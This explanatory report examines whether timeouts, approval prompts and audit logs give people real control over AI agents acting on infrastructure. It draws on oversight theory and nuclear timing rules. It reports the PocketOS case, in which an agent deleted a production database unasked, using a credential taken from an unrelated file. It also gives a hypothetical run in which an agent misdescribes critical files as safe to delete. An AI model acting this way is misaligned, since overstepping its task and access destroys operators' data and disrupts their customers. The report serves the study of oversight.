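# Human oversight of AI agents that act on infrastructure: do timeouts, approval prompts and audit logs give people real control?

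## How agents act on infrastructure and where people are placed to oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools, such as shell commands or cloud interfaces, over many steps. Organisations now let agents work on infrastructure, which includes the computing, network and physical systems that other services depend on, from production databases to power and water. Human oversight means supervising these agents to prevent harm or repair it. Usually, a limit such as a timeout ends each run, a prompt holds risky steps until a person approves them, a log records what happened, and someone is available to take over. Whether these measures give people control depends on how an agent reaches the systems it changes and where people are placed along that path.

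### How a model's text becomes a changed system

An agent is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes the rest of the agent as an "action layer" of software that carries out the model's plans with tools, memory and outside services. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. This loop continues until the model marks the task as done or something stops it.

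The most general of these tools is the command line, where one line of text can list files, restart a service or erase a disk. Cloud providers offer programming interfaces that let a single request create a server, delete it or open a firewall. In factories and utilities, commands often reach the machinery through a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves. An agent with access to the plant's supervisory software can change a set point, such as the pressure a pump should hold, and the controller then adjusts the equipment to match.

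All of these systems require credentials, such as a password, key or token, which show that the caller has the right to make the request. Credentials therefore limit what an agent can do. If an account has the right to delete a database, a valid delete command from that account will work even if the command is a mistake. An agent that runs under an engineer's own account can do whatever the engineer can, including things nobody had in mind when they set the task.

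Many tool calls only read information, such as the free space on a disk. Most of the difficulty of oversight lies in state-changing actions, which are tool calls that alter a system. A conventional clean-up script also alters systems, but whoever installs it can read it beforehand. Passi and Singh write that users of an agent delegate discretion as well as action, meaning that they hand over the judgment about how to do the job. The agent generates its commands during the run, so nobody can check the full list in advance.

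### One run, step by step

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's database server has a 500 GB disk that is 94 per cent full, and an engineer tells an agent to bring usage below 70 per cent. The run limit, which is the timeout or budget that stops the agent, is set by the engineer at thirty minutes and forty tool calls. The agent may read anything and delete temporary files and cached downloads on its own, but it needs approval for any other deletion. This is a bounded run, a stretch of autonomous work that ends at a preset limit of time, steps, spending or permission.

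The agent first checks the disk usage and lists the largest directories. The software records each call in the audit log, which the company keeps so that it can later inspect the agent's actions, approvals and results. The agent then deletes 55 GB of temporary files and downloads, which its permissions allow. Usage is now 83 per cent, so the job is not finished.

The next candidate is a 90 GB directory called "archive_old". The permissions do not cover it, so the software holds the delete command and sends the engineer an approval prompt, a request that blocks one action until a person allows or refuses it. The prompt shows the command, the size and the model's description, "old archive files, safe to remove".

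Despite the name, which somebody chose during a migration two years ago, the files are the database's change records. The backup software has stored them there ever since. Together with the last full backup, they let the company rebuild the database as it stood at any moment after that backup. If the agent deletes them, the database keeps running and the disk has room again, so nobody notices the loss until someone needs a restore.

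If the engineer allows the command, usage falls to 65 per cent and the run ends successfully. If the engineer refuses, the agent looks for space elsewhere. If the engineer is at lunch, the outcome depends on the approval timeout, which sets how long the agent waits for an answer and what happens if none comes. Here the software waits ten minutes and then treats silence as a refusal. If it were set to treat silence as approval, it would delete the archive.

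The run limit stops the agent from doing more, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it takes effect halfway through the deletion, half the archive is already gone. In this company, the on-call engineer is the human fallback, the person expected to stop the agent, take over its task or repair the damage. Once the archive is gone, the engineer can make a new full backup, which protects the company from then on, or restore the files from a disk snapshot, if one exists. The audit log will show which command removed which files and who approved it, but it doesn't contain copies of the files.

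### Approving, watching and reviewing

People often describe all of this as having a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different positions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts them by causal role, and the easiest way to apply the distinction is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is *in* the loop, the process cannot produce its result without their contribution. A person *on* the loop is outside a process that finishes by default, but can prevent, modify or override the result.

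The engineer in the example held both positions within a few minutes. The engineer was a gate for the archive. For the temporary files, the engineer could have watched the commands and pressed stop, but the agent did not wait for approval.

A person's role can easily change from gate to switch without anyone noticing. Baum and Laux point to an influential scale of automation levels, on which a machine that acts once a human approves is one step from a machine that gives the human a limited time to veto. Despite that small step, the human's causal role differs in kind. The approval timeout in the disk run can make the same change. The engineer is a gate if the agent treats silence as a refusal, but has only a ten-minute veto if it treats silence as approval. In the second case, an engineer who is at lunch has no part in the decision.

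A colleague who reads the audit log the next morning can tighten the permissions for later runs but cannot reverse a deletion that has already taken effect. If the agent had instead moved the archive to a holding folder that empties after a week, the colleague could move it back despite the same delay. Baum and Laux would count the colleague in this second case among the watchers, only with some latency, because the review comes before the decision takes effect.

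People in different positions also see different parts of the agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. An engineer who had approved "clear temporary files, then remove old archives" would have been in that position. The paper also notes that if an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible action, the person has only been notified.

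People can also exercise oversight before the run. The engineer who chose the limits and permissions had already shaped what the agent could do. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight, provided the person can inspect how the agent behaves and revise the limits accordingly. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that agents make it indispensable, because reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and reviewing overall patterns is too coarse for harms that become visible only once many small steps have added up. They propose writing down rules, values and escalation conditions beforehand, so that prompts and interruptions come at points a person has chosen.

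Passi and Singh, who call similar work "steering", describe a tradeoff. Too little guidance leaves the agent to fill in the user's meaning, while spelling out every important detail takes so much effort that delegation loses its benefit. A rule against deleting anything the backup software uses would have saved the archive, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

### What would make the control meaningful

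A person can hold one of these positions without being in control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions for a person to be able to do that, each necessary and together sufficient.

The person needs *causal power*, the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The person also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough for the purpose, even if not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. The third condition is *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course and follow it through. Exhaustion rules this out, and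 a job so dull that a normal mind wanders can too. Finally, the person needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for other interests.

In the disk run, the engineer at the prompt has causal power but poor epistemic access. An on-call engineer woken at three in the morning may have little self-control. An engineer whose manager counts closed tickets has a reason to press "allow" that has little to do with risk.

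Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because the causal power, epistemic access and self-control it requires are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation therefore cannot make people responsible just by putting their names on a rota. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. Time pressure reduces effectiveness because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, even to press the button.

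Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* for the debate on autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners had agreed on "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it meant. Their account covers the whole system of people and machines and sets two necessary conditions for such control.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A system meets this condition if it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. The disk agent has the same flaw. The engineer wants to delete files that nobody needs, but the agent selects files that are large and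 have "old" in the name. The results look good on most servers, where these are largely the same files, but on this server they differ.

Baum and colleagues use a later refinement of this idea, which separates proximal reasons, close to a single action, from distal ones such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. The agent follows the proximal reason (free some space) faultlessly but misses the distal one (keep the database recoverable). A human colleague would probably have learned the distal reason through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that neither reliably conveys such reasons to an agent, so they want them written down.

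Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose the agent's developers know that it guesses from directory names but regard deletions as the customer's responsibility, while the engineer accepts responsibility but believes that the agent checks the backup settings. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though several people are involved.

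Human presence alone does not satisfy this theory, which requires that the agent track the right reasons and that the right person understand it. But nobody has to approve an action as it happens, since people can exercise control through technology and from a distance. An agent with no approval prompt could therefore be under meaningful control if it met both conditions. The theory leaves open the moral question of which reasons are relevant, and people who accept both conditions can still disagree about whether a given system meets them.

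Passi and Singh come closest to describing daily work with agents. They name four components of effective oversight: *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it fails, *observation* of its actions and intermediate steps, *control* over its tools, data and permissions, and timely *intervention* when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Unlike Sterz and colleagues, they address much of their advice to builders and employers, who decide whether the overseer has the information, time and authority to intervene.

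For a single action and a single person, these accounts reduce to one question: could this person have noticed, understood and prevented or reversed this action in time? Noticing requires observation and attention, understanding requires knowledge of the system and the situation, and preventing or reversing requires causal power. "In time" means within the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a harmful action to the last point at which anyone can undo the harm. The person's intentions don't affect the answer, because someone who could have stopped an action and chose not to had control and misused it. A fair answer depends on what the person could have known at the time, since a deletion is easier to understand after an attempt to restore the data has failed.

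Oversight is effective if it can change an outcome. It is nominal if an organisation has assigned and documented it, whether or not it can change an outcome. The difference matters in law, because the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and it matters to the person doing the overseeing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control where people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone better placed to absorb blame than to stop an accident. The engineer in the disk run could be in this position, because the audit log records that the engineer approved it.

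Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. This is the better measure for an arrangement that covers thousands of runs, but a weak one for a single run, which may have ended well by luck.

At the prompt, the engineer noticed the deletion and had ten minutes to refuse it with one keystroke, but had only the model's own description to go by. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see into the loop independently. The oversight here was close to nominal, because ten minutes was long enough to open the backup settings but the engineer had no reason to look. One more line in the prompt, stating that the backup software writes to this directory, would have given them a reason. The colleague who reads the log the next morning may understand everything and still be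 unable to reverse the deletion, unless the disk has a snapshot from before the run. With a snapshot, restoring the archive takes an hour's work, which is soon enough unless someone needs it earlier.

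## How much time a person has to intervene

The engineer in the disk run had ten minutes to decide because the software held the delete command. When an action needs no approval, the system starts to change at once. Whether someone can still prevent or repair the harm depends first on how long they take to respond and how long the harm stays reversible.

### The timing condition

A person can intervene in time only if four delays add up to less than the intervention window:

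*time to raise an alert + time to notice it + time to understand it + time to act < intervention window*

The time to intervene starts at the first sign of the harmful action, which may be a line in a log that nobody is reading. The time to raise an alert runs from that sign until a system sends a person a message. The time to notice runs from the message until the person reads it and turns to the problem. This might take seconds for a phone call and a weekend for an e-mail. The person then needs time to understand what is happening and choose a response. The time to act includes carrying out the response and waiting for it to take effect.

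Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a company's database. The deletion takes ten seconds and leaves no copy. Monitoring software tests the database once a minute and calls the on-call engineer after two failed tests.

In a second case, the agent switches off the job that removes old log files. The logs then grow by 5 GB an hour on a 500 GB disk that is 70 per cent full. After thirty hours the disk is full, the database stops, and the company loses orders it cannot recover. The monitoring software sends an e-mail when the disk is 90 per cent full. It arrives at midnight, and the engineer reads it at eight in the morning.

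| | Deleted volume | Growing logs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Notice it | 3 minutes | 8 hours |
| Understand it | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Act | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| **Total** | **16 minutes** | **29 hours 30 minutes** |
| **Intervention window** | **10 seconds** | **30 hours** |

Even if the company halved every delay, the response would take eight minutes, and the deleted volume's data would be gone after ten seconds. To save the data, the company has to give the engineer more time to intervene, either by making the agent wait for approval or by keeping deleted volumes for a while before erasing them.

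The engineer saves the second database with half an hour to spare. The margin is so small because the alert comes after twenty of the thirty hours. If the monitoring software sent it at 80 per cent, the engineer would have ten more hours.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee success, but someone who doesn't have it cannot prevent the harm, whatever their skill or authority.

### The PocketOS deletion

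On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

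To do that, it needed a credential that Railway would accept, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's own write-up, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

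The agent then sent a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's programming interface accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The volume's backups were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if the agent did make that guess, nothing in its exchange with Railway would have corrected it.

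Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but ten minutes is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took. Someone watching the run might have had an earlier sign when the agent began looking for a token in files unrelated to its task. But Crane doesn't say how long the search lasted, and the watcher would have had to guess what the agent would do with the token.

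On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He adds that the delete request also made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

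There was therefore more time to reverse the data loss than to prevent the disruption at the rental desks. The data was still recoverable on Monday, but only by Railway, and PocketOS did not know that the copies existed. The disruption could be prevented only until the first customers arrived on Saturday morning, and recovering the data later could not undo it.

PocketOS was also fortunate. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period in Railway's documentation applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. Railway's staff therefore knew before the PocketOS deletion that the programming interface bypassed this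 safeguard.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour period for reversing a deletion to requests sent through its API. A person who needs ten minutes to react can now reverse such a request, if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider how it presents the different kinds of token.

This protects volumes from deletion, but an agent that holds a database password can still erase a volume's contents without asking Railway to delete the volume. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply called this and the PocketOS case "very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway had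 a snapshot for that.

### Two failures of ordinary automation

At PocketOS the damage was complete before anyone knew about it. In other failures the harm keeps growing while people investigate, so any delay makes it worse. Published timelines of two conventional software failures, neither involving an AI agent, show how people spent that time.

The first is the trading failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened. In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned that function on, so new orders activated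 it on that server.

The old function split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had moved the part that counted the purchased shares, so the function no longer recognised when an order was complete and the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of those minutes.

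The first sign came at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the order router and the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the losses began. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Under the timing condition, the window was long enough for staff to intervene, but it passed before they noticed the problem.

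When the market opened, senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring tool did not display the account's $2 million limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They misunderstood the cause and, in one attempt to fix it, removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because the old function was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there.

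Knight's staff could have disconnected the system from the market without knowing the cause of the problem. The SEC found that Knight had not given them the clear guidance they needed on when to do this. Such guidance can reduce the time to understand, because a person only has to recognise that something is badly wrong before stopping the system. They can look for the cause afterwards, when delay no longer adds to the losses.

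Stopping the faulty program would not have ended the harm in the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which the company describes in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS uses automation to keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date.

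Several copies of a program independently apply new lists of addresses. On 19 October, one copy was unusually slow and overwrote a new list with a much older one. Another copy was clearing out old lists at the time and deleted the one that had come back into use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, this removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry in the Northern Virginia region. New connections failed immediately, and the automation could not repair the entry.

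AWS engineers began work immediately but did not identify the DNS entry as the source until 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the outage began. The failure had also damaged internal tools they needed for the recovery, which they had working again by 1:15. They restored the DNS information at 2:25. Some customers could not connect until 2:40 because their computers had stored the faulty result.

By then other systems had failed as a result. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was down. When it tried to reconnect to them all, requests expired faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and the engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

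Diagnosing the original fault took less than a tenth of that time. If an agent had emptied the same entry, its audit log might have shortened the 50 minutes, but the engineers would still have had to do most of the repair.

People also had almost no chance to prevent the outage, because the only warning was that one program was running slowly. During the outage, faulty health checks led automated systems to take working equipment out of service. AWS has since announced that it is limiting how much capacity these systems can remove from a single load balancer, a service that distributes traffic among servers. This would give people more time to intervene in that part of a similar failure.

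### When a safety plan may rely on a person

In all three cases, the organisation learned during the emergency how long its people needed. Nuclear regulators ask plant owners to work this out in advance. An owner who wants to count a human action as a safeguard has to show that people can complete it in time, or provide a different safeguard.

The 1984 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must do it. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, calculates the time for diagnosis separately from the time for the action. The standard includes a safety margin, so operators should normally be faster than it assumes.

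The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies similar reasoning to fires. Its 2007 guide NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, covers work that plant staff do by hand outside the control room, such as opening a valve, to bring a reactor to a safe state. Plants normally protect the equipment needed to reach that state with fire barriers, distance and sprinklers. The guide helps NRC staff judge requests to rely on manual actions instead.

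The method compares the time available with the time required. The clock starts at T0, the first indication of a fire. At T1 the staff have confirmed the fire and located it. At T2 they have finished the action and checked that it worked. T3 is the deadline for completing the action to keep the reactor safe. The plant has to show that T2 plus a margin for uncertainty comes no later than T3.

The margin is there because an action can be feasible without being reliable. In the NRC's example, a crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible within the available time. It is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly under varying conditions.

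The plant measures the time required by timing a randomly selected crew in a demonstration. It is not allowed to choose the crew with the most recent training or lay out the tools beforehand. The time includes finding the procedure, making radio calls and walking to the equipment. A demonstration still leaves out much of what could happen in a real fire, such as smoke, water on the floor or a jammed valve.

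The NRC asked six experts how much longer the work would take in a real fire. For one set of actions that took 24 minutes in the demonstration, they estimated 28 to 46 minutes. For a harder set that took 32 minutes, they estimated 43 to 60. The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC presents this factor as an illustration and does not require it.

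Doubling the time required also changes the result for the growing logs. After the alert at 90 per cent, the engineer has ten hours and needs nine and a half, which is enough time. Doubling raises the time needed to nineteen hours. An alert at 80 per cent would give the engineer twenty hours, one more than the doubled figure. Doubling is a crude allowance, but it covers an engineer who misses the first e-mail or tries the wrong remedy first.

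The guide also requires that the equipment, instruments and radios people need still work despite the fire, and that the people who perform the action not be members of the fire brigade, who would already be busy. AWS's engineers would have had trouble meeting the first requirement, because they had to repair their own tools before they could continue the recovery. If a plant cannot complete the demonstration in time, it has to change the action or use another safeguard, such as a fire barrier with automatic sprinklers.

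NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, opposed a proposed rule that would have let plants rely on human actions in place of physical fire protection. It pointed out that most of the more than 400 public comments on an earlier draft had taken the same view. The NRC later abandoned the rule, although plants could still apply for individual exemptions. The group's objection also has merit outside nuclear plants, because a successful demonstration shows what a crew can do on the day of the test, whereas a fire barrier doesn't depend on who is on shift.

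Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that faults needing a response in less than about 30 minutes should trigger safety systems automatically. The plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without human action. ONR counts this time from when the operator receives the indication, so a slow alarm does not reduce the time the operator has. ONR also cites guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives a possible minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

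ONR justifies the 30 minutes by reasoning that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It does not claim to have measured how long people need. Knight's staff made this kind of early mistake when they removed the working code. The AWS engineers took 50 minutes to diagnose their fault, which suggests that half an hour is not especially generous for an unfamiliar fault, even when experts start at once. If the analysis shows that operators need longer than 30 minutes, ONR expects the plant to use the longer time.

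During that period, the rule also allows operators to start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

ONR allows shorter times where the task is simple and the person is already engaged in it. Its example is a crane driver, who is watching the load, faces only a few possible faults and can make all of them safe by stopping the crane. A person watching an AI agent may be in a similar position if stopping the agent is always safe. But if the agent has moved half a database to a new server, stopping it may leave both servers unusable, so the person has to understand the situation before acting.

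These periods come from an industry with trained crews, written procedures and simulators, so a software company cannot simply adopt 30 minutes as its own limit. ONR lets simpler facilities argue for shorter periods, and it warns that time may not be the main influence on performance. A company can more easily adopt the method than the numbers, by measuring how long its staff take to intervene, adding a margin and comparing the result with the time before the harm becomes permanent.

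Engineers at chemical plants and refineries often use *layer of protection analysis*, which estimates how often an accident would occur and then reduces that figure for each independent safeguard. Even when an operator has enough time to respond to an alarm, engineers usually count the response as no more than a tenfold reduction, which assumes that it fails at least once in every ten times it is needed. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, the alarm and the operator together bring the estimate down to once in a hundred years.

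The response earns this credit only if the operator has a clear alarm, a known action to take and enough time to complete it. The alarm must also not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. By the same reasoning, a company could not count an engineer's response to an agent's harmful action as a safeguard if the engineer would hear about the action only from that agent.

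## Timeouts: limits on a run and what happens when nobody answers

Engineers use the word "timeout" for both run limits and approval timeouts. A run limit restricts how much an agent can do while nobody is looking. In the disk run, it was the thirty minutes the agent had for the whole job. An approval timeout determines what happens when nobody answers a prompt, which matters most at night and at weekends. In the disk run, the agent waited ten minutes for an answer.

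### Who enforces a run limit

Limits on steps and spending are usually part of the program that runs the agent's loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes two in the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. One caps the number of turns (rounds of tool calls and their results), and the other caps the cost in dollars. Both are off unless a developer sets them, although Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production.

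The budget includes spending by subagents, which are agents that the first agent starts. Once total spending reaches the cap, the agent can't start more subagents, and the software stops any still running in the background. The turn cap is easier to exceed because if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches it, the software starts a new turn for that message and counts from zero again.

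An agent can also overshoot a spending cap. In *When the docs fall short*, LinuxJedi tested the cap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With a cap of one cent, a request for an essay cost more than eight cents before the program reported reaching the limit. LinuxJedi attributes this to the program adding up the cost only after each reply. If that is right, a single agent overshoots by about one reply at most, which matters little on a budget of $50.

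Several agents that share a budget can overshoot it by much more. Suppose $10 remains and five subagents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds $10 and starts work that costs $8, so together they spend $40. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a test of this kind thirty times with an ordinary shared counter, and the agents overspent every time. They never overspent when the counter let only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money.

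AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent's own loop and checking them before each call, so that a manipulated prompt can't override them. It also recommends separate limits for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day. The daily limit catches overspending that builds up across runs, even when each run stays within its own limit.

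The company that hosts an agent can also end a run by shutting down the machine. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* describes this for AgentCore, a hosting service that gives each agent session its own small virtual machine. By default, AWS shuts the machine down after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and customers can raise both limits to 14 days on one type of machine. Nobody can reset the eight-hour clock once the machine has started, but the session can resume on a new machine, so a task can run longer than the limit.

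Finally, the service that receives the agent's calls can limit how long it accepts a credential. AWS offers a login token for its Aurora databases that lasts 15 minutes. The token's expiry prevents new logins with that token but doesn't end open sessions, so an agent that connects 14 minutes after the token is issued can still be deleting rows 26 minutes later.

Some systems let agents renew their credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes tokens that last for one task, which an agent can renew if the work takes longer. A renewal cannot add permissions, and the number of renewals is limited. Without that maximum, the agent could keep extending its own time limit.

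Agents on AgentCore can also request temporary credentials that are narrower than their standing permissions, according to AWS's security blog. These credentials restrict only the calls the agent makes with them, because it keeps its standing permissions.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

A limit that ends a run prevents the next call, but the last one may still be taking effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. A server may finish an action after the agent has stopped waiting for the reply. A check straight afterwards may show the old state because the change has not reached every copy of the data. An operation with several parts may complete only some of them and still report success.

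Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider for a new database server and stops waiting after 30 seconds. The provider finishes creating the server five seconds later. If the agent tries again, the company gets two servers. If the run limit stops the agent before it retries, there is only one server, but the audit log shows only a failed request, so nobody knows to use the server or switch it off.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) treats a run with duplicate effects as invalid, while a run that safely aborts can be correct. By that standard, a run limit should be judged by the state of the system afterwards. Stopping an agent while it is only reading does no harm, but if it has changed a database password and updated only six of the ten services that use it, stopping it then leaves the other four unable to log in.

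AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* therefore recommends clean-up routines for sessions that time out. It recommends timeouts mainly to free computing resources from unexpectedly long loops, so a team that copies only the time limit still has to deal with half-finished work. AgentCore shuts a machine down within 15 seconds, which leaves little time for clean-up.

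One remedy is to set the limit in two stages. In a 30-minute run, the software could stop the agent from starting new operations after 27 minutes and leave three minutes to complete or reverse the current one. Another is to group the agent's changes. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that records them as a transaction, which it can abort as a whole. Neither remedy helps with an irreversible operation.

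### Which harms a run limit contains

Suppose an agent takes one state-changing action every 20 seconds and has a limit of 30 minutes. It can take 90 actions. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destructive, independently of the others, the chance of at least one destructive action in the run is:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.9%*

With a 15-minute limit, the agent can take 45 actions, and the risk per run falls to about 0.45 per cent. But if the job takes 90 actions, the company needs two runs, and the risk over both is 0.9 per cent again. A hundred 30-minute runs and two hundred 15-minute runs each add up to 9,000 actions, with a 59 per cent chance that at least one action is destructive. To lower that figure, the company has to make each action safer or give the agents less to do.

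Shorter runs help when the danger grows during a run, for example when an agent misreads something early on and builds on the mistake. Suppose each of the first 45 actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destructive, and each of the next 45 has a 3 in 10,000 chance. One run of 90 actions then has a risk of about 1.8 per cent, while two runs of 45 have a combined risk of about 0.9 per cent. This works only if the second run starts afresh, because an agent that reads notes from the first run may repeat its mistake.

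Run limits are most useful against loops, in which an agent repeats the same step without making progress. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches agents' source code for loops with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. In one case, an assistant in NVIDIA's public code asked the model to try again whenever its reply was empty. Each retry added a line to the conversation, and nothing limited the number of retries.

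The major frameworks for building agents already provide limits on repetition, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers leave them out, switch them off or put them where they don't cover the loop. The 47 projects are less than 1 per cent of those searched, but the program missed at least seven other loops. The researchers examined only code, so their study doesn't measure how often these loops run out of control in use.

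Khan collected 63 reports of agents overspending, from 21 projects. Retry loops were the most common cause among these reports and 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for reports of overspending, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

A cap on model costs also doesn't cover everything an agent can spend. The Claude Code option that LinuxJedi tested counts only calls to the model. If an agent in a loop starts a server every 20 seconds, a thirty-minute run limit stops it at 90 servers. If each costs $2 an hour, the company keeps paying $180 an hour after the run ends, until someone switches them off. Over a 60-hour weekend, that comes to $10,800.

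In all of these cases, each step adds to the harm, so a run limit reduces it. But a run limit doesn't protect against harm that a single call can do. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with one request, and any limit long enough for useful work would also have allowed that request.

### When nobody answers a prompt

If nobody answers an approval request, the software can refuse the action, go ahead with it, keep waiting or ask someone else. Current products differ widely in which of these they do.

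AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives general guidance to companies that build agents on its cloud. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows developers how to pause a task until someone approves it, using an expense claim as the example. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* covers agents that work with factory equipment and divides their actions into "autonomous", "supervised" and "controlled".

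| | How long the agent waits | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, general guidance | The customer decides | Another reviewer gets the request, or the software falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action |
| Cloudflare, expense example | 7 days, with a reminder after 4 hours and escalation after 24 | The task ends with an error |
| HiveMQ, built-in default | 5 minutes | The action goes ahead |
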